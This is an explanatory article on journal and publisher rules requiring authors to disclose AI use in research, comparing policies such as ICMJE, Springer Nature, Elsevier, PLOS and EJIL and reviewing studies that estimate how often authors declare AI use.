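# Disclosure rules for AI assistance in research and their effect on scientific reliability

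## What AI disclosure rules are and how they are supposed to work

An AI disclosure rule, set by a journal, conference or research funder, requires authors to state whether and how they used artificial intelligence in their work. The author's statement, made on a submission form or in the paper, is called a declaration. Journals began to write these rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text or code from a written prompt. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their fields. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required a declaration, and by October nearly 800 more did. Only 27 journals in the January count banned AI use outright.

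An LLM can now take part in every stage of research. Before a study starts, it can search and summarise the literature and propose hypotheses. During the study, it can write and run the analysis code, interpret data and images, build models, generate synthetic data and, in mathematics, produce proofs. Afterwards, it can draft the paper, translate it and polish the English. Agents, LLM-based systems that carry out long series of steps with little supervision, can combine several of these stages. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* treats disclosure as especially important for agents because they can work independently and contribute a substantial part of a study.

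Writing use means applying AI to the text of a paper, for example to correct grammar, translate or draft. Research use means applying AI in the study itself, for example in design, data, code, analysis or proof. The difference matters for reliability because an LLM-written analysis script can change a study's result, while polishing a sentence does not. The boundary is not always clear, because an author who asks a chatbot to draft the background section is making a writing use but may still end up with a fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. Early recommendations from the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME), *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* (Zielinski, Winker and colleagues, 2023), address this difficulty by putting a middle category, "the generation of ideas and text", between simple word-processing and substantive research.

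### From submission to retraction

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is a small group of general medical journal editors and representatives of related organisations. It publishes recommendations on how to conduct, report and publish medical research. Editors in other fields would recognise most of the process they describe.

One author, the corresponding author, submits the manuscript and the paperwork stating who the authors are, which ethics committee approved the study, and what financial interests the authors have. An AI declaration is usually included with these forms or in the manuscript. An editor reads the submission and may reject it without outside review, which is called desk rejection. Otherwise, the editor sends it to reviewers, experts who usually do not work for the journal. They read it in confidence and return criticisms for the authors to answer.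 The editor then decides whether to publish the paper. Under ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, the editor may overrule the reviewers, and may reject a paper even after accepting it if doubts arise about its integrity.

Reviewers rely mostly on what authors choose to report. Some journals have an independent statistician analyse clinical trial data, and some require authors to share their data, but ICMJE leaves these requirements to each journal. It also concedes that the value of peer review is widely debated. A reviewer who receives a table of results and a paragraph of methods often cannot tell that an LLM wrote the code that produced the results.

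ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* sets out what a journal should do when someone finds a mistake in a published article. For an error of fact, the journal should publish a correction notice and a new version of the article. If the error is serious enough to invalidate the conclusions, the journal may need to retract the paper, which means marking it as unreliable but leaving it in public view. Retraction with republication is an intermediate option for an honest error that changes the main result while the underlying science still holds up. If an editor suspects misconduct but the facts are not yet clear, the journal can publish an expression of concern. The investigation often falls to the authors' university or hospital, which has powers over its staff that a journal lacks.

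### The rules of 2023

ChatGPT began to appear in bylines a few weeks after its public release. Dunne's *Can ChatGPT be your coauthor?* cites one such paper, on nursing education, which the journal listed as written by "O'Connor S, ChatGPT". The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) describes at least some of these bylines as experiments to test the limits of authorship and make a point.

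Publishers responded to ChatGPT within weeks, but the two most prominent responses differed. In January 2023 Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and nearly 3,000 other journals, adopted the principles that no LLM may be an author and that researchers who use one should document the use in the methods or acknowledgements (reproduced in NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT*, 2023). That same month, Science's *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (2023) went much further, barring AI-generated text, figures and images from the journal's papers and classing any violation as scientific misconduct, on a level with altered images or plagiarism.

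The ban lasted about ten months. On 16 November 2023, Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reported that the *Science* journals had dropped what they called a "very restrictive stance". Authors could now include AI-written content if they acknowledged and explained it. According to slides hosted by the National Academies, the revised policy also required authors to declare the version of the tool and the prompt.

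By then two bodies with influence over many journals had ruled out AI authors and made it compulsory to declare AI use. One was the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose members are mainly journal editors, along with publishers and universities. It offers them guidance and education on handling misconduct and related disputes. In its position statement of 13 February, COPE (2023) told authors to name the AI tool and describe how they had used it, whether for writing, images, or collecting and analysing data. The other body, ICMJE, added AI to its recommendations in May, as EMWA's *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)* (2023) records. The approach soon reached fields far from medicine. The American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement as its own policy, published as AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

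*Policies on Artificial Intelligence Among Academic Publishers*, an audit of 163 publishers by Ng, Bhavsar and colleagues, found that only 56 had a public policy on authors' use of generative AI between September and December 2023. None of the 56 allowed an AI author, 49 required disclosure and four banned AI from manuscript preparation completely. The Scholarly Kitchen complained that publishers had focused on the obscure problem of chatbot bylines and neglected everything else researchers might do with AI. The audit partly supports this, since the early rules were mostly about writing. Of the 56 publishers, 33 permitted AI for drafting sections such as introductions, but only 18 permitted it in research methods such as data analysis.

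### Why an AI system cannot be an author

The case against AI authorship starts from what authorship is for. It gives credit, and it also marks out the people who must answer for the work. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

1. a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to its data, analysis or interpretation;
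2. drafting the paper or reviewing it critically;
3. final approval of the version for publication;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity get a proper investigation.

An LLM could plausibly satisfy the conditions on contribution and drafting, but it fails those on approval and accountability, the two that Zielinski and colleagues single out. COPE's statement adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare whether it has a conflict of interest or manage copyright or licences. Zielinski and colleagues also note that a chatbot has no affiliation independent of its developer.

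In practice, accountability means that when a reader finds that the numbers in a paper do not add up, somebody has to produce the data, explain the choices and, if the explanation is bad enough, lose a position or a reputation. A chatbot will produce an explanation on request, but no university employs it and it has no career to lose. The argument therefore depends on standing rather than ability. It applies equally to a system that corrected the punctuation and one that found an entire proof, so better models do not change it.

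The argument also creates the need for declarations. ICMJE recommends acknowledging people who helped but do not qualify as authors, and specifying what they did. It also expects each author to know which co-author is responsible for which part of the work. If an LLM did one of the parts, no co-author is responsible for that part unless a human takes responsibility for it. COPE holds the human authors fully responsible for everything, including whatever an AI tool produced. However, they may not be able to answer for an analysis or proof they did not work out, and doing so gets harder as the AI's share of the work grows.

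### What a declaration is for

People who agree that authors should declare AI use often want different things from the declaration, and each aim calls for different information.

Reproducibility requires the most detailed disclosure, because a researcher who wants to repeat a result that an LLM helped generate needs to know how it was generated. Zielinski and colleagues ask for the full prompt, the time and date of the query, and the tool and its version, and they hope the same details will help to identify falsification. These details may still not be enough to repeat the result, since the same prompt can give different output on a second run and companies withdraw old models. For LLM-written code, sharing the code itself is more useful. However, *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* found that authors who included an AI declaration did not reliably share code or data,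 even when the declaration named a tool and described its purpose.

Holding authors accountable requires a record that investigators can consult later. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* presents the declaration as context for an inquiry and support for due process, so it protects an honest author as well as exposing a dishonest one. Disclosure also matters for credit, which depends on describing the work truthfully. The ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue, in a paper cited in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), that undeclared AI use can distort the scientific record by hiding who did which part of the work. This concern would apply even if every AI-assisted result were correct.

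A declaration may also help editors and reviewers see which parts of a paper need closer checking. For this reason, *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes giving editors a complete account at submission, so that they can assess the reliability of the work, and giving readers detail in proportion to the risk that AI influenced the science. Editors need this information before they decide on the paper, so a sentence that authors add to the acknowledgements after acceptance comes too late, though it would be enough for giving credit.

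The last aim is to deter careless use. An author who has to write down how she checked the references is more likely to check them, and Zielinski and colleagues ask authors to specify what they did to ensure that every reference is accurate. Most declarations require less. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) raises the worry that a reporting duty with no clear purpose shifts authors' attention to compliance. An author can report a use of AI accurately and still lack good grounds for the resulting claim.

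These aims do not apply equally to writing use and research use. Reproducibility matters a great deal when an LLM runs an analysis but hardly at all when it corrects a preposition. ICMJE's recommendations reflect this difference by asking authors to report writing use in the acknowledgements and research use in the methods section. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, who were early supporters of compulsory declaration, go further in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025). They now argue that authors should not have to declare writing use, because the general arguments for disclosure do not apply to it.

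### From a declaration to fewer errors

Credit requires only that the declaration be true. A gain in the reliability of published research requires a good deal more, and the reasoning behind it depends on five links:

1. Authors declare their AI use truthfully.
2. Someone other than the author can check the declaration.
3. A false or missing declaration has consequences.
4. Editors, reviewers or readers act on what the declaration tells them.
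5. The declared use is related to whether the paper contains an error.

Suppose a researcher has an LLM write the code that merges two sets of patient records, and the code silently drops every patient with a missing entry, which reverses the result. She declares that an LLM wrote the code, so the editor picks a reviewer who can read code. The reviewer asks for the script and finds that it drops patients. Now suppose that half of the researchers in her position declare their use of an LLM, editors act on half of those declarations, and the closer review finds the error half of the time. The rule then catches one such error in eight. These figures are made up, but because all three steps must succeed, the rule can miss most errors even when each step works moderately well.

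That multiplication leaves out checking and consequences, which affect the author's earlier decision to declare. If nobody can tell a false declaration from a true one, honest authors bear whatever suspicion a declaration attracts, while everyone else avoids it. COPE's 2025 guidelines at least set out a penalty. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that they list undisclosed involvement of AI among the forms of misrepresentation for which journals should consider retraction. The duty to declare can also prevent an error more directly, if it makes the researcher test her script and fix it before she submits, even if no editor reads the declaration.

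Reviewers have limited time, and a declaration of AI use helps them use it well only if papers that declare AI use are wrong more often than the rest, or wrong in ways that the declaration helps to locate. A bare yes or no becomes less useful as AI use becomes general, and ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section new in January 2026, already describes the use of AI as ubiquitous. Suppose that 95% of papers involve AI, that all of them declare it, and that they are twice as likely as the others to contain a serious error. A journal that gave extra scrutiny to every declared paper would scrutinise 95% of its submissions to cover about 97% of those with serious errors, hardly better than choosing papers at random. A reviewer would have somewhere to start if the declaration said that an LLM wrote the code for the main analysis and that nobody had rerun the analysis by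 other means.

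## What the rules now require

How specific a declaration an editor receives depends on the wording of the journal's rule, and publishers rewrote much of that wording in 2026. ICMJE added its section on AI in January, and Elsevier revised its policies in August. Oxford University Press (OUP) and Springer Nature both announced new guidance on 10 September, and PLOS, a non-profit publisher of open-access journals, explained its own update on 2 December. As in 2023, they all hold human authors responsible for everything in the paper. They differ on which uses authors must declare, where they must declare them and how much they must write.

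### Which uses count

ICMJE has the widest wording. Its *Use of AI by Authors* recommends that journals have authors state, when they submit a paper, whether any "AI-assisted technologies" helped to produce it. Its examples are chatbots, image creators and LLMs. It doesn't exempt small uses or define "AI-assisted", so a grammar checker that runs on a language model arguably counts. ICMJE only makes recommendations, and each journal still has to write its own policy. The policy at the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) is about as broad. *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026) requires authors to disclose any AI tool they used in preparing the manuscript or in the research behind it.

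According to Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, Elsevier's authors need not declare basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation, but they should declare a tool that makes "substantive changes to sentence structure, organization or content". They should also describe any use of AI in the design, methods, data collection, analysis or interpretation of their research. Elsevier bans a few uses, mostly involving images, even if authors declare them. Authors may have AI draw a flow chart, but they may not use it to create or alter microscope pictures or X-ray scans that represent data they never obtained.

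PLOS also requires authors to declare AI that generated or revised content or supported the research, but not AI that only improved the language, according to Manusights, a commercial site that advises authors on journal requirements. PLOS's *Research integrity and publication ethics* describes the 2026 update as bringing the rules for authors, editors and reviewers into one policy and clarifying what to disclose. Routledge (2026) presents the update to *PLOS Medicine* readers in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

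OUP asks for less precision. In its September guidelines, as summarised in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026), it expects book and article authors to be transparent about "any significant use" of AI tools. De Gruyter Brill's *AI-Policy for Authors* sets a similar threshold, requiring disclosure where AI output "significantly contributed" to the work and exempting simple proofreading and copy-editing.

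Springer Nature, by contrast, previously exempted "AI assisted copy editing" from disclosure in its policy *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, as it stood in July 2025. Its current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says that authors should declare it.

The editing clause is a small part of a larger redesign. In *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*, the publisher explains that it no longer wants to focus on whether an author used AI, and prefers to look at how she used it and what risk that brought. It therefore sorts uses into three colours:

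- Green uses help with expression, organisation or efficiency and do not influence scientific judgement. Examples are polishing the language, suggesting a structure, cleaning data and comparing methodological options.
- Amber uses may influence interpretation but stay under human control. Examples are recommending a statistical test, looking for patterns in exploratory data and extensive copy editing.
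- Red uses replace human judgement or hide what happened, and Springer Nature forbids them. Examples are fabricating data or citations and presenting AI-generated analyses as a human's.

The table makes disclosure a condition of permission for amber uses, but for green uses it includes only the comment that disclosure "enhances trust and transparency". The same guidance elsewhere instructs authors to declare any use, so in practice the colour has little effect on disclosure and mostly indicates how carefully an author should check the output.

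The sorting is questionable even for that purpose. "Comparing methodological options" is green and "recommending statistical tests" is amber, yet a chatbot that compares two tests will usually end by recommending one. The script that silently dropped patients would probably be green too, since Springer Nature lists data cleaning there. Green may be meant for uses that are easy to verify, but the script was easy to verify and its author still had not checked it.

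The red column also leaves unclear whether authors may use an LLM for core research reasoning if they disclose it, a question that will matter more as AI does more of the research. The table lists using an LLM for "core research reasoning without disclosure" as red, so disclosure may move this use into amber. The press release, however, lists using AI to generate conclusions among the forbidden uses, with no exception for authors who disclose it.

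### Where the declaration goes and what it contains

ICMJE asks for the declaration in both the cover letter and the paper. The editor can use the cover letter when choosing reviewers, while reviewers and readers rely on the paper. AJPS similarly uses a questionnaire at submission and a statement in the text or footnotes. PLOS asks for the declaration in the body of the article rather than in the cover letter, according to Manusights. It can go in a dedicated part of the methods, in the acknowledgements or in a figure legend.

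Elsevier and Springer Nature also require a separate statement on AI use. At Elsevier, authors use this statement to disclose AI use in preparing the manuscript. They describe AI use in the research in the methods section and mention any AI-made image again in its caption. At Springer Nature, an "AI Use Declaration" at the end of the paper describes AI use in writing in full and refers readers to the methods section for AI use in the research.

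Some declarations may never reach a reader. The *OLH Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) of the Open Library of Humanities, a publisher of open-access humanities journals, does not require its journals to print an AI statement with every article. An editor can still act on what the author reports privately, but a reader who doubts the article years later would not have that information.

The minimum disclosure is short. ICMJE asks which tool the authors used and for what purpose. Elsevier also asks them to confirm that they reviewed and edited the output. PLOS, according to Manusights, asks for the tool and purpose, which parts of the work the AI affected, and how the authors checked what it produced. That last requirement is rare and probably the most useful. The statement "We used a chatbot to write the analysis code" would satisfy a rule about tool and purpose if it named the chatbot,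 but a reviewer still couldn't tell whether anyone had tested the code.

A few journals ask for far more. If AI carried out an analysis, produced a table or wrote code, the *Philippine Journal of Otolaryngology Head and Neck Surgery* requires authors to say so in both the abstract and the methods section. They should also supply the details WAME recommended in 2023, including the full prompt. Springer Nature's guidance has a comparable list in a later paragraph, covering tool versions, dates of use, prompts and the extent of the AI's contribution, but its main instructions on the declaration include none of these.

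Requiring "the full prompt" made sense when an author typed one question and copied out the answer. A coding agent, which writes, runs and debugs programs, may receive dozens of instructions over several days and read hundreds of files. Disclosing only the first instruction would technically comply with the rule but explain very little. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* is more practical. It lets the society's journals ask for prompts and outputs, which authors can supply as supplementary files. Authors can do this only if they have kept them, so De Gruyter Brill tells authors to keep records of their AI use from the start of a project.

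The rules are most alike on who is responsible for the result. ICMJE makes the human authors responsible for the accuracy of AI-assisted material, for citing the right sources, for permissions and for keeping plagiarism out of text and images. Elsevier and Springer Nature have authors accept this responsibility in the declaration. ICMJE also does not accept AI-generated material as a primary source.

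An author can sign that sentence without being able to vouch for everything in her paper. Suppose her English is weak and she has a chatbot translate the paper. She can check that the numbers and references are unchanged, but she may be unable to tell whether "may be associated with" became "causes", a change that matters to anyone relying on the finding. She is responsible for the mistake because she signed, but signing does little to help her find it.

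### How much is "significant"?

Several of these thresholds depend on an adjective, so authors have to judge whether their own use meets them. OUP uses "significant" and Elsevier uses "substantive". The Open Library of Humanities requires authors to declare "substantial and known uses" of generative AI in the research underlying an article, according to Research Information's *Open Library of Humanities publishes community-informed AI policy*. Springer Nature distinguishes "polish or refine the language" from "extensive copy editing".

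The word "known" is a sensible concession because, as the Open Library of Humanities observes, AI is now built into websites, search engines and ordinary software, so an author may use it without realising. But it also means that authors who never check whether their tools use AI have less to disclose.

More careful definitions would help only partly, because the thresholds measure different things. Elsevier's threshold for writing use depends on how much the AI changed the text, Springer Nature's on how much it influenced judgement, and PLOS's on whether it worked on content or only on language. A chatbot that rewrites every sentence of a discussion section without altering a claim has changed the text enormously but hardly influenced the science. If a chatbot instead advises the author, in one line, to exclude participants over 80, that advice may determine the result even though none of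 the chatbot's words appear in the paper. A rule that measured only text would not cover this advice, which is why Elsevier needs its separate clause on research use.

Translation shows how hard it is to separate language from content. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Programming*, a computing journal that aims to be consistent with the policies of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), distinguishes generative tools from more limited writing tools. Generative tools, such as LLMs, create new content from a prompt. Limited tools, such as spelling correction, grammar checking and translation, act on existing content. A chatbot used for translation fits both categories, because the journal defines them partly by tool and partly by task.

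Because of this vagueness, two honest authors who used the same tool in the same way can reach opposite conclusions about whether to mention it. When a paper has no declaration, the editor cannot tell whether its author used no AI, used some but thought it insignificant, or used a great deal and chose to hide it. In OUP's own survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unclear about what they should disclose.

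Vagueness also makes the rules harder to enforce, because an author accused of hiding AI use can reply, perhaps truthfully, that she thought it counted as light editing. It makes compliance harder to measure too, because estimates of AI use based on the style of published papers include polishing that many rules exempt. Some of the disclosure gap, the difference between estimated and declared use in the same papers, may therefore come from use that authors didn't have to declare.

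One remedy is to abolish the threshold and require authors to declare all AI use, as ICMJE and AJPS more or less do. Authors then only have to judge what counts as AI. However, almost every paper ends up with a declaration, and a reviewer has to search a list of spelling tools for the one line about the regression model. Exempting grammar checks therefore seems right, since they rarely introduce an error that matters and leaving them out makes the rest of the declaration easier to notice.

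Another remedy is to list examples, as Springer Nature does in its colour-coded table. John Benjamins, an academic publisher that updated its policy on 26 November 2026, lists under separate headings the uses that authors may leave undeclared and the uses that it does not permit. It adds that disclosing an unethical use does not make it acceptable. Lists leave less to the author's judgement than adjectives do, but they quickly go out of date. Springer Nature's table does not mention coding agents, though many scientists would think of them first.

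The STM association, a trade body for academic publishers, tried to establish a shared vocabulary for describing AI use in manuscripts. It released a draft, *Classifying AI Use in Manuscript Preparation*, and published the final classification in September 2025. STM's *Nature survey on #genAI* presents the draft as a response to the lack of consensus among more than 5,000 researchers surveyed by *Nature* about AI in writing and reviewing. Joris van Rossum, who directs the programme, hoped publishers would adopt the terminology.

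The STM classification describes kinds of AI use. According to Library Learning Space, STM meant it as a framework from which each publisher would develop its own policy, so two journals could adopt every term in it and still require different declarations. It also covers only manuscript preparation. It does not cover analysis run by an AI agent, where a shared vocabulary would do more for reliability.

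### When the journal weighs the contributions

The *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL) introduced its first policy on generative AI in July 2026. Authors must disclose their use of AI, but the most contested clause limits how much they may use. Akira Kato, a critic of the policy, describes its structure in *Generating the New World* (2026), a post on the journal's blog, EJIL: Talk! A submission must contain a significant intellectual contribution, and the named authors' contribution must clearly outweigh that of the AI. To apply this, an editor asks whether a human who had done what the AI did would have deserved to be a co-author. If so, the paper fails.

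AI tools can't be listed as authors because they can't be held accountable for the work, but EJIL's test depends only on what the AI contributed. EJIL could therefore reject a paper for AI assistance that an ICMJE journal would have the author describe in the methods section.

Kato doubts that anyone can apply the test. Legal scholars have no settled view on when a research assistant deserves co-authorship rather than an acknowledgement. Even collecting literature requires judgements about what is relevant. He cites the legal scholar Joseph Weiler's advice that academics discuss co-authorship with their assistants from the beginning, and infers that someone who was not involved will struggle to settle the matter afterwards. An editor reading a submission is in that position. Kato also notes that the policy calls the authors' contribution "intellectual" but does not use the word for the AI's,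 which he takes as a sign that the analogy with a human assistant is fragile. He worries that an unclear test, combined with a duty to disclose and the threat of severe sanctions, will deter scholars from legitimate uses of AI, and that other journals will copy the policy.

Niccolò Ridi disagrees. In *Can We See Generative AI in International Law Blogging?*, also on EJIL: Talk!, he calls the policy "carefully worded and wisely narrow". Academics have also long lived with vague norms of co-authorship. But when those norms fail among humans, somebody usually loses credit, while under this policy the authors lose the paper.

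Combining such a test with a disclosure rule creates a further problem. Every use that an author declares is evidence that the AI did too much, so an author close to failing the test is better off declaring little, although hers is the declaration editors most need. The general policy of OUP, which publishes EJIL, has no comparable weighing of contributions. Kato notes that several other international law journals follow that policy.

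The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* gives the clearest reasons for a restrictive policy. Its policy, dated 7 October (BJPS 2026), is openly precautionary. The editors expect to revise it, and they assume that being too restrictive is less risky than being too permissive. They also regard philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons", which aims at understanding as well as at true statements. On that view, a sound argument produced by a machine lacks something the journal exists to publish. A medical journal has much less reason to think so. If an AI system finds a real drug interaction, patients benefit regardless of who understood it first, and editors need the declaration to help them decide whether the interaction is real.

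### One paper under five rules

A hypothetical epidemiologist in São Paulo studies whether night shifts raise blood pressure in nurses. An AI search tool finds earlier studies for her. A coding agent writes the code for her regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of night shifts while holding age and weight constant. She writes the paper in Portuguese, a chatbot translates it into English, and an AI grammar tool checks the final version. The table shows what she would have to declare under five of the rules, on their most natural reading. It includes the rule of a political science journal, although her paper would be outside that journal's scope.

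| Rule | Translation | Literature search | Regression code | Grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Cover letter and acknowledgements | Cover letter, and methods if the search was part of the study | Cover letter and methods | Cover letter and acknowledgements, if the checker counts as "AI-assisted" |
| Springer Nature | AI Use Declaration | AI Use Declaration, and methods if the search was part of the study | Methods and AI Use Declaration | AI Use Declaration |
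| Elsevier | Separate AI declaration, probably | Separate AI declaration, or methods if the search was part of the study | Methods | Nothing |
| PLOS, as Manusights reports it | Unclear | Methods or acknowledgements | Methods | Nothing |
| AJPS | Text or footnote, and questionnaire | Text or footnote, and questionnaire | Text or footnote, and questionnaire | Text or footnote, and questionnaire, if "any" tool means any |

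All five rules would have her declare the regression code, which is reassuring because this use is the most likely to change her result, but they differ in how much a reviewer would learn from the declaration. For ICMJE, she could write only that a named coding agent wrote the regression script. Elsevier wants research use described "in a reproducible way", so she should probably share the script, or at least specify the model in enough detail for someone else to fit it. Springer Nature tells authors to validate AI-assisted statistics and to cross-check the AI's suggestions with another tool or an expert, but its instructions for the declaration do not require her to report these checks. PLOS would have her explain how she checked the output. She might write that she fitted the same model by hand in a second program and got the same estimates. If she had not checked the output, a reviewer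 could notice that the explanation was missing.

The rules differ most on the translation. ICMJE and AJPS cover it because they cover every use. Springer Nature's list of green uses includes "translation, structuring or clarifying reviewer comments", which may refer to translating a paper or only to translating what reviewers wrote. If it means only reviewer comments, a full translation might be amber, as extensive writing support. She would have to declare it either way. Elsevier's announcement does not mention translation, but replacing every Portuguese sentence with an English one surely changes the sentence structure. At PLOS the answer depends on whether the chatbot generated an English text or improved the language of an existing one, and both descriptions are fair.

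Where she should disclose the literature search depends on how she used the results. In a systematic review, the search is the study, so any of these rules would place the disclosure in the methods section. Her search only supplied background, and Elsevier counts summarising literature and identifying research gaps as help with preparing a manuscript, so the disclosure probably belongs in the separate declaration. Springer Nature requires her to verify what the tool found, because AI can produce fabricated or outdated references. A declaration would not reveal the more common failure, in which the tool misses two studies that found no effect and she never learns they exist.

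OUP's "significant use" standard would be the hardest for the researcher to apply. The regression code is significant and the grammar check isn't, but she would have to guess about the translation and the search. If she were a lawyer submitting a statistical study of court judgments to EJIL, the code could lead the journal to reject the paper, since in many fields a person who had written the whole analysis would expect to be a co-author.

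Authors also become subject to different rules without intending to. Suppose an Elsevier journal rejects the epidemiologist's paper and she submits it to a Springer Nature journal eight months later. Her AI Use Declaration must now include the grammar check, which Elsevier did not require her to disclose. She had no reason to record which tool she used, and she may no longer remember using one.

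## How often authors declare AI use

Estimates of how often authors declare AI use range from one in a thousand published papers to almost two-thirds of submissions to a conference. Some of this variation reflects real differences in habits between fields, but much of it depends on where researchers look for declarations and how journals ask for them.

### What researchers can count

The simplest count uses submission forms. If authors must answer a question about AI before uploading a manuscript, the journal can divide the number of yes answers by the number of submissions. This count includes papers that the journal later rejects, and authors cannot overlook the question. It still depends on honest answers and on what each author considers AI use. Outsiders also have to wait for the publisher to release the numbers.

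Anyone can search published papers for declarations of AI use, but the search will miss declarations that are worded unusually, appear in unexpected places or were made only on the submission form. It can also wrongly count papers that mention ChatGPT only because they study it. Because publication takes months, papers that appear in a given month reflect authors' earlier habits.

Neither count shows how many authors had something to declare. To find out, researchers estimate AI use from the papers' text and compare that estimate with the declarations. The difference is called the disclosure gap. The estimate may come from an AI-text detector, which classifies papers one at a time and is sometimes wrong, or from a statistical method that estimates AI use across a whole literature. Both methods analyze only prose, so they miss AI use by an author who had an LLM write all of her analysis code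 but wrote the paper herself. They may still detect strong signs of AI use in a paper whose author had a chatbot smooth her English. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found that only about one in seven economics working papers that declared AI use also had text that looked AI-written.

### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

Some words have become much more common in scientific papers since ChatGPT's release. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) found that "underscore" appeared in engineering journal abstracts 24 times as often as the pre-2023 trend implied, and "intricate" almost six times as often. People used "underscore" before 2022, so a single use proves nothing about the paper that contains it, but an excess that large across a million papers needs an explanation.

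Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, turned such shifts into an estimate, which they applied to 1.12 million preprints and published papers. Their method treats a body of text as a mixture. Let h(w) be the frequency of a word w in text that people wrote, m(w) its frequency in text that an LLM wrote, and α the AI share of the mixture. The expected frequency of the word is then

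f(w) = (1 − α) · h(w) + α · m(w)

Suppose that "pivotal" makes up 1 in 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts, 11 in 1,000 in AI abstracts and 3 in 1,000 in the abstracts a journal published last year. On that word alone α is 0.2, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. Another adjective would give a slightly different answer, so the method uses many words together. In its simplest form, it picks the α that makes the observed word counts n(w) most probable, by maximising

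L(α) = Σ n(w) · log[(1 − α) · h(w) + α · m(w)]

The method estimates α for the whole set of texts, not for individual papers. An α of 0.2 could mean that an LLM wrote a fifth of the abstracts in their entirety, or that it wrote a fifth of the sentences in every abstract. An abstract polished by an LLM keeps many of its author's words, so it counts as only a fraction of an AI-written abstract. If the method works as intended, the share of papers that an LLM helped write or polish is therefore probably higher than α.

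The reference text also goes out of date. Cokyasar found that between the first and second halves of 2025, "showcase" fell by 34% and "crucial" by 21%, while "paradigm" rose by 78%. An estimate that relies on words typical of older LLMs will miss some newer use. People who read a lot of LLM prose may also start to write like it, which would raise the estimate.

### Declarations in published papers

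He and Bu applied the mixture method to the adjectives in more than 5.2 million abstracts published in their 5,114 journals between January 2021 and June 2025. Estimated AI use rose steeply from 2023. It rose fastest in the physical sciences, in journals that publish mostly open access, and in countries where English is not the main language, especially China. It grew about as fast in the 70% of journals with an AI policy as in the rest, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Three other ways of estimating AI use, including a commercial detector, gave broadly similar trends. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 24 February 2026, and its title describes the result as a failure to "curb the surge".

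Hardly any of these policies banned AI use, so it is odd to judge them by whether they reduced it. A disclosure rule could succeed even if AI use doubled. He and Bu partly accept this in their discussion, where they suggest that the policies may really aim to regulate AI use and prevent misconduct.

The comparison is weak even as a test of whether policies restrain use. He and Bu knew which journals had a policy in 2025 but not when each journal had adopted it. A journal that wrote its first policy in December 2024 could therefore count as having one throughout 2023, which makes the two groups look more alike than they were. They also recorded only whether a journal had a policy, so a vague sentence on a publisher's website counted the same as a compulsory question with a box to fill in. The study therefore cannot show whether some kinds of rule work better than others.

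He and Bu's search for declarations bears more directly on compliance. They obtained the full text of 164,579 papers, 75,172 of them from 2023 or later, and looked for statements that the authors had used AI for writing. They found 76, about 0.1% of the papers from 2023 or later. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. They then divided α, their estimate of AI use, by the declaration rate for that last quarter and got about 40, which implies an α of roughly 17%.

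The 0.1% figure understates how open authors were about AI use by 2025. More than half of the 75,172 papers came out in 2023, and authors must have written many of those before ChatGPT existed or before their journal had a rule. The 0.43% figure is a better guide to recent practice, but the sample has only 4,513 papers from the whole of 2025, so 0.43% amounts to at most 19 declarations. With so few declarations, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 25 to 1 to about 65 to 1, even before accounting for other sources of error.

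He and Bu describe their ratio as 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use for each one that declares it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported that one in 40 papers "suspected" of using AI tools admits it, but the mixture method cannot identify individual papers. If α is closer to a share of text than a share of papers, more than 17% of papers involved AI and the true ratio is higher than 40 to 1. However, the estimate includes polishing, which He and Bu say they cannot separate from drafting. Many journals exempted polishing from disclosure, so some of the 40 may have had nothing to declare.

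The search probably missed declarations too. He and Bu report statements from the methods and acknowledgements, but some publishers, such as Elsevier, put them in a separate section. Their supplement lists a search pattern for sections with an AI heading, but it matches only headings where "AI" or "LLM" comes before "declaration", "statement" or "disclosure", so it does not match one that begins "Declaration of generative AI". The papers were also unusual, because two-thirds came from journals where more than three-quarters of the articles are open access, while such journals published only about 27% of the papers in the wider collection.

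Cokyasar's study of engineering avoided several of these problems. He drew 12,866 full texts, mostly at random, from 250 journals, included subscription articles, and weighted the sample to match the literature. He then read every document his search flagged to separate authors who had used an LLM on their text from those who only wrote about one. No article from 2015 to 2022 contained a declaration of AI writing, and only one from 2023 did. The share reached 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025.

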